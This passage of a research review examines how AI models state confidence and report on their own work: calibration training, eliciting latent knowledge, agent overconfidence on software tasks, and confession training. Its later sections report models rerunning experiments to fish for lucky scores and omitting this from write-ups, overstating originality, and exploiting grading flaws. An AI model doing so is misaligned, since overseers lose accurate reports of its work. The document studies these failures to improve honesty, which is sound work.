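### Training on sampling agreement

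If agreement between a model's sampled answers is a better candidate for its credence than its past accuracy, researchers could train the model to state its level of agreement instead. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B after preregistering the method and success criteria. Before training, the model gave nearly maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, and its AUROC was 0.554.

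Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set a confidence target based on how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Under the registered plan, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. On those questions, the number of correct samples is the same as the number that gave the most common answer, so the model was learning to state how often its samples agreed.

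The attempt failed. AUROC fell to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the model gave nearly maximum confidence even more often. Cacioli traced the failure to the selection of questions. The model tended to get a question right all ten times or not at all, so after the selection almost every target was 95%, and the model had hardly any examples of low confidence to learn from.

Cacioli then repeated the training on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the targets between questions, AUROC stayed at 0.501, so the model must have learned from the targets rather than the format. But the model learned to give only two ratings, 5% and 95%. It was right on 22.3% of answers rated 5% and 77.1% of those rated 95%, so both ratings were too extreme by 17 to 18 points. Accuracy on trivia again fell by more than 7 points.

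The change also meant that the second experiment trained the model to predict its accuracy, using targets based on an answer key. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its sampling agreement is 100%, but the target was 5% because none of the answers was correct. The experiment therefore can't show that a model has learned to report how settled its own answers are. A cleaner test would set the targets from agreement alone and choose questions with a wide range of agreement.

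### Whether the honesty carries over to a new listener

The main tests of RLCR and ConfTuner changed the subject or the format of the answer but not the user, so they don't show whether a trained model would state the same confidence to an admiring user and a harsh critic. A change of subject alone raised RLCR's ECE from 0.03 to 0.21, so there is no reason to assume its calibration would hold under every other change.

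During training, a model could learn to state its chance of being right to anyone who asks, or only in response to prompts that look like the training prompts. Both habits earn the same reward, and they would differ only with an unfamiliar kind of user. Developers may later train the model on human approval. If people prefer confident answers, this adds a reward for sounding sure, and the best report moves up again by k/2.

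To test this, researchers could ask a model the same questions before and after calibration training, with a neutral user, an admirer and a critic. They should compare how much its stated confidence varies across the three users, since calibration can improve without reducing that variation. They could then add objections with no supporting reasons and check whether the model backs down less after training. If training included several kinds of listener, the test should use different ones.

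Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, explain why training a model to be honest is harder than rewarding one honest report. In some auctions, bidders do best by bidding exactly what an object is worth to them, but only because the seller hands over the object. A model in ordinary use gets no reward for an honest answer, so training has to produce a model that stays honest without a reward.

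### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its trainers can't observe. Friedl and colleagues use one network of causes and effects to represent the world and another to represent the model's beliefs about it. They call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the model's network. A football referee who trusts a reliable linesman and repeats a mistaken call is honest but not truthful.

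If the trainers can always check the truth, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones, because a model does best by giving the answer it considers most likely. The difficulty is with questions they can't check. Suppose a model learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer marks its judgements. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. If the engineer is right about every piece of code in training, both strategies get full marks. But when a flaw is too subtle for the engineer to notice, an honest model calls the code incorrect, while a model that imitates the engineer calls it correct.

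Friedl and colleagues prove two results. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every fully capable model ends up imitating the evaluator. For example, an engineer who always overlooks a certain kind of error rewards the model for overlooking it too. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest model or an imitator, and feedback on answers can't guarantee which.

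The second result, which gives the paper its title, applies to training methods that don't favour any one of the models that perform optimally in training. It shows that such a method may produce an imitator, not that it probably will. Real training methods may favour one kind of solution over another, perhaps because it is simpler, and the theorem doesn't establish which kind. It also doesn't rule out methods that use a model's internal activity as well as its answers. The proofs assume that the model and its trainers represent the world using the same variables, and that the model is never wrong about what it observes.

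The theorems concern assertions, such as "The sun is shining", not degrees of belief. A model that gives sunshine a 60% chance, rain 20% and fog 20% is honest by this definition if it says that the sun is shining, and it would be equally honest if it gave sunshine a 99% chance. If it says "The sun is shining, and I'm 95% sure" when its credence is 60%, only the assertion is honest. A training method could therefore solve the problem as Friedl and colleagues define it without changing performed confidence.

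The same difficulty seems to arise for stated probabilities, although the theorems don't cover them. A scoring rule compares the model's number with a verdict on its answer, so the model does best by reporting the probability of a favourable verdict. Suppose a model is 60% sure that some code is correct and 95% sure that the engineer grading it will approve it. The Brier score rewards it for saying 95%. An automatic answer key can instead lead a model to report too low a number. In Damani and colleagues' main experiment, an answer counted as right only if its wording exactly matched the key. If a model is 90% sure that its answer is true but only 60% sure that the wording will match, it does best by saying 60%.

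## What models say about the work they have done

A quiz answer is complete without a statement of confidence, but longer work usually comes with a report. When an *agent*, a model that uses tools over many steps, repairs a program and then writes "all tests pass", that sentence is part of what it delivers. The person who asked for the repair may install the repaired program without reading the code. This report is a self-assessment even if it doesn't state confidence as a number.

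A report can be rosier than the work for three reasons:

- **Misjudgement.** The agent had the relevant evidence and read it wrongly, for example by taking a serious warning for a harmless one.
- **Failure to check.** The agent never ran the test that would have exposed the fault.
- **Withheld doubt.** The agent found a reason to doubt the result, recognised it as one, and left it out of the report.

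A report is insincere only if the agent withholds doubt, and the exact wording can determine whether it did that or just failed to check. An agent that ran no tests and writes "this should work" has failed to check. If it writes "all tests pass", its own record of the work contradicts the claim.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models from late 2025 attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The tasks required changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. A second agent, running on the same model, then estimated the chance that the work would succeed. It could read the files but couldn't run any code.

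Before the work, the estimating agent had only the task description and the existing code. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished change, called a patch, and judged whether the patch was correct. In a variant of this last stage, it was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows average estimates, some calculated from the published gaps between estimate and success rate.

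| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Estimate from the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Gemini put the chance that its finished patches worked at 77%, but only 22% did, the largest gap at that stage. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

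Seeing the patch didn't help the models tell good work from bad. AUROC fell from 0.62 before the work to 0.58 after it for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini, and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. With 100 tasks, none of these drops is statistically significant, but a model that has read the solution should do clearly better than one that hasn't. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the right name for a browser setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. The same model raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

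Models' estimates of their chance of success fell steadily during the work, in Claude's case from 58% to 37% to 17%. They fell as much on tasks the models went on to solve as on tasks they failed, so the decline does not seem to reflect growing awareness of trouble. Claude's estimates fell by 46 points on the tasks it solved and 38 points on the tasks it failed. When Claude saw only the finished patch, its estimates averaged 61%. On the same set of tasks, it was therefore 10 points too pessimistic in its last estimate during the work and 34 points too optimistic when it saw only the patch.

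#### The worker and the onlooker

These estimates came from an onlooker that hadn't done the work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the agent doing the work. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs, and estimated their chance of success after each tool use. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so they got better at telling the two apart at first and later got worse. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The models set to reason at length were no better than the others at predicting their success.

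If models grow more confident while doing a task but less confident while observing one, that would fit the earlier finding that models rate an answer higher when it appears as their own. But the two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so the contrast is only suggestive. A clean comparison would give one copy of a model its own unfinished work and another copy the same record labelled as someone else's.

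The onlooker design also limits what we can conclude about sincerity from Kaddour and colleagues' headline figure. Their estimator had no work of its own to defend and no customer to reassure. It also couldn't run the tests, so the experiment was partly responsible for its failure to check. But an agent that knows it couldn't test a patch should allow for that, and giving a 77% chance of success to patches that work 22% of the time is still a misjudgement.

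### What an instruction to find faults changes

Asking for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. The expected calibration error for finished patches fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

The bug-hunting versions still scored poorly, with Brier scores of 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. If each model had stated its own average success rate for every patch, the scores would have been lower, and therefore better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

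The patch and the model are the same under both prompts, so the lower number is a kind of framing effect. But the difference isn't performed confidence if the bug-hunting agent learned something new before giving its number, and it often had the chance to. The bug-hunting agents took 23.4 steps on average, compared with 12.7 for ordinary reviewers. One ordinary reviewer gave 85% to a one-line repair in a library catalogue because the line matched others around it. The bug hunter followed the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the new field anyway, and said 25%. The repair failed. The first reviewer hadn't looked that far, and nothing suggests that it knew about the later function.

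Averages tell a different story for different models. Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimate fell on patches that worked and on patches that didn't:

| Model | Fall on working patches | Fall on failed patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
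| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The prompt lowered GPT's confidence in all patches, whether they passed or failed. Ordinary recalibration of the first review worked far better, with an ECE of 0.01. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on failed patches, which suggests that they found real faults, though with so few tasks these differences could also be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and p = 0.09 for Claude).

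There are two possible explanations for why GPT's stated confidence fell evenly across good and bad patches. The model may have treated the instruction as a cue to sound stricter. Or it may have looked for problems and lowered its confidence in every patch because almost any patch has an untested edge case. In the second case, it may really have believed less in the patches, though for poor reasons.

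An experiment could separate the effect of wording from that of evidence by saving the notes from both reviews and giving each set to fresh copies of the model that can't investigate further. For each set of notes, some copies would get a neutral question and others an instruction to be critical. Wording caused the drop if the estimate falls to 61% whenever copies are told to be critical, even with the ordinary reviewer's notes, while evidence caused it if the estimate falls whenever they have the bug hunter's notes, even with a neutral question. Even a pure wording effect wouldn't show that GPT believes 61% and was performing when it said 73%, because asking for faults can push an estimate below what the model believes as easily as a friendly prompt can push it above.

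Getting a second opinion from another company's model doesn't solve the problem either. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but were right on only 13% of those. After a search for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Predictions and risky work

If a model didn't believe its optimistic forecasts, it might turn down work it claimed it could do. Barkan and colleagues examined both models' forecasts and their choices about whether to accept work.

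The researchers tested forecasts on 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model stated its chance of solving a task, then attempted it in a separate conversation. The researchers switched off extended reasoning so that a model couldn't privately solve the task before making its prediction. Every model from the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at giving higher chances to the tasks they went on to solve. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at this ranking than weaker ones. In the Claude family, each more capable model was less overconfident, and the ranking seemed to improve from a low starting level.

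To study the models' choices, the researchers offered them contracts for the same kind of task, which paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. Each model saw nine contracts in a row and could see the results of earlier ones. It stated its chance of success before accepting or declining each contract. The researchers picked the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

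GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many contracts as before and made no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract and began to make money. However, its stated chances of success fell much less, and it got no better at ranking the tasks. All models kept predicting success more than half the time, even after a run of failures.

#### Honest optimism or inflated numbers

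Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' choices were roughly rational given their stated chances, provided one allows for a dislike of losses. If a lost dollar counts L times as much as a gained one, a contract is worth taking when

p > L / (1 + L)

The threshold is 50% when L = 1 and 67% when L = 2. A cautious model with L = 2 whose estimates fall from 70% to 65% would go from accepting every contract to accepting none. A model can therefore report its confidence honestly and still accept far fewer contracts after that confidence drops slightly.

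The match between stated confidence and choices is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, because the researchers inferred the dislike of losses from the same choices. Suppose a model with no dislike of losses adds 15 percentage points to every estimate it states. It stops accepting contracts when its credence falls below 50%, so its stated estimate at that point is 65%. An honest model with L = 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86 would also stop at a stated estimate of 65%.

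Varying the stakes would distinguish the inflating model from the honest one, as with the bets on outside events. If success paid $9 and failure still cost $1, the inflating model would accept whenever its credence was above 10%, which it would report as 25%. The honest model would accept above 1.86 / (1.86 + 9), or 17%. This comparison wasn't possible because the contracts all had the same stakes. The models also gave the number and the decision in the same conversation, unlike in the medical experiments, so one could influence the other.

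### Recognising a failed attempt

The gap between confidence and ability is easier to see in small models. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two 9-billion-parameter models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models. The tasks involved typing commands to configure systems, process data or repair software. The models estimated their chance of success from the task description alone. Each prediction in the table is the model's success rate on a single attempt plus its published overconfidence.

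| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite: tasks solved | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| TBLite: overconfidence | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| TBLite: implied prediction | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: tasks solved | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: implied prediction | 77% | 56% | 63% |

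On TBLite, the easier benchmark, the models' success rates differ by 31 percentage points, but their predictions differ by only 9. GLM-5.2 is the least overconfident mainly because its success rate is closest to the roughly 80% that all three predict. On one task about a login service, Qwen and GLM both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

The models took some account of difficulty, since all three lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark. But their success rates fell further, so their overconfidence rose by 2 or 3 points.

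Suvarna and colleagues then tested whether the models could recognise success afterwards. Qwen made 32 attempts at each task, and each model read the records, scored every attempt and selected the one it judged most likely to have worked. On TBLite, picking at random would find a working solution 42.0% of the time, and a perfect judge would find one 85.0% of the time. Qwen selected a working solution 54.2% of the time, Tmax 55.4% and GLM 64.6%.

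All three judges read the same records, which include error messages and test output from the original attempts, and none could run anything new. The differences between them therefore reflect judgement rather than effort spent on checking. Even GLM recovered only about half of the possible improvement. In the worst example, Qwen classed 31 of its 32 attempts at a task as successful when only one had worked. Its forecast before starting, an 18% chance of success, was closer to the truth than its verdict afterwards, as in Kaddour and colleagues' browser case.

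Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failed attempts. In every model, the most frequent faults included weak verification, repeating steps and ignoring the specification. The small models showed all three more often than GLM.

### Reports on research

Software tasks usually come with tests, so anyone can check whether a model's report is true. Research has fewer such safeguards, so readers have to rely more on the write-up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on its own work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round, which used 11 tasks, from designing charts to drafting short articles.

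One model in that round overstated a finding but showed no sign of concealing anything. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It mistook these failures for an important discovery about what the models could do, and presented them as one. Checking a few of the empty answers would probably have revealed the mistake.

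*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks the models relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that preference can praise its work sincerely and still mislead the person it reports to. Asking it to compare its draft with an alternative won't correct the report, because the same preference affects the comparison.

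Models don't always favour their own work. In a small test of 25 tasks by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. GPT's preference was partly justified, since its patches worked 13 points more often than Gemini's across the full set of tasks.

#### Reruns that the write-up left out

The most direct evidence of withheld doubt comes from another Epoch project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of training language models. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen. Sol achieved about 15% of that technique's gains after adjusting for Sol's slower training, and Fable achieved none.

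Both models reported better results than this. When they made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If results vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will beat the average by about 1.5 points. The reported score is then a real measurement, but it isn't evidence that the method works.

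The models' written records show that both recognised this. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also overstated how original the methods were, even where the model's reasoning showed that it had started from existing work.

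This differs from every other case in this section because the model stated the reason for doubt before writing a report that omitted it. Neither misjudgement nor a failure to check easily explains that. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating on purpose, confused or incoherent. An agent on a very long task may also have lost track of its earlier notes by the time it writes up the results. And nobody varied the intended reader, so the omissions might be a habit learned from scientific papers, which seldom describe failed runs, rather than an attempt to impress anyone.

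### A separate channel for confessions

Developers could try to get the missing information by asking for a second report under different incentives. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published by OpenAI researchers in December 2025, proposes a way to do this. After a model gives its main answer, it is asked for a *confession*, an account of whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short or was unsure. In training, the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and whether the model admits or hides a fault doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. The aim is to remove the bonus for sounding sure from the confession.

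The researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as making up facts or exploiting flaws in the grading. The model often admitted in its confession what it had left out of its answer, and training improved this modestly. Averaged over the tests, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

That figure combines how often the model broke its instructions with how often it concealed doing so. If the model broke its instructions in 44% of cases, it concealed one violation in ten. If it did so in 8.8%, it concealed half. To judge the confessions, a reader needs to know what share of violations the model admitted and how often it confessed to violations it hadn't committed. A model that always confessed would admit every violation, but its confessions wouldn't help a reader tell when it had broken its instructions.

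A confession that contradicts the main answer suggests that the model withheld doubt, but only if it did no new checking in between. The question "what did you get wrong?" tells the model to look for faults, and could lead it to notice an error for the first time. A confession that admits no fault is harder to interpret, because a model that sincerely believes its broken patch works has nothing to admit. The training also depends on a grader that can recognise an honest confession, so it has the usual problem with faults the grader can't see.

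### Evidence that would identify withheld doubt

To show that an agent withheld a doubt, researchers must establish that it had the doubt when it wrote the report and would have mentioned it under other incentives. A failed test in the record doesn't establish that the agent had the doubt, since it may have misread the result. If the agent gives a lower confidence when asked later, the question may have prompted new thinking.

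Copying the agent when it finishes, as in the test proposed for social pressure, would deal with both problems. One copy reports to a customer who will accept or reject the work. Another reports to an auditor who scores the report only on its accuracy. A third decides whether to spend part of its budget on another test before handing the work over. None may inspect anything further, so any differences between them come from the audience or the choice they face.

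| Cause | Report to the customer | Report to the auditor | Choice about another test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudgement | Confident | Equally confident | Declines, seeing no need |
| Failure to check | Confident | Equally confident, unless asked what it tested | Declines, or accepts if reminded that it hasn't tested |
| Withheld doubt | Confident | Less confident, and names the problem | Accepts, and tests the part it doubts |

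To rule out that the auditor's copy is merely playing a cautious character, researchers could run each task twice, once normally and once with a planted fault that makes a visible test fail. Suppose the report to the auditor falls from 85% to 40% when the fault is present, but the report to the customer falls only from 85% to 80%. A generally cautious manner would lower both of the auditor's figures. Here only the fault lowers them, so the agent has taken it in, and the customer's copy has left out

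(85 − 40) − (85 − 80) = 40 points

of the change. The planted fault has to be one that the agent understands, which researchers can check by showing the same test output to a fresh copy and asking what it means.
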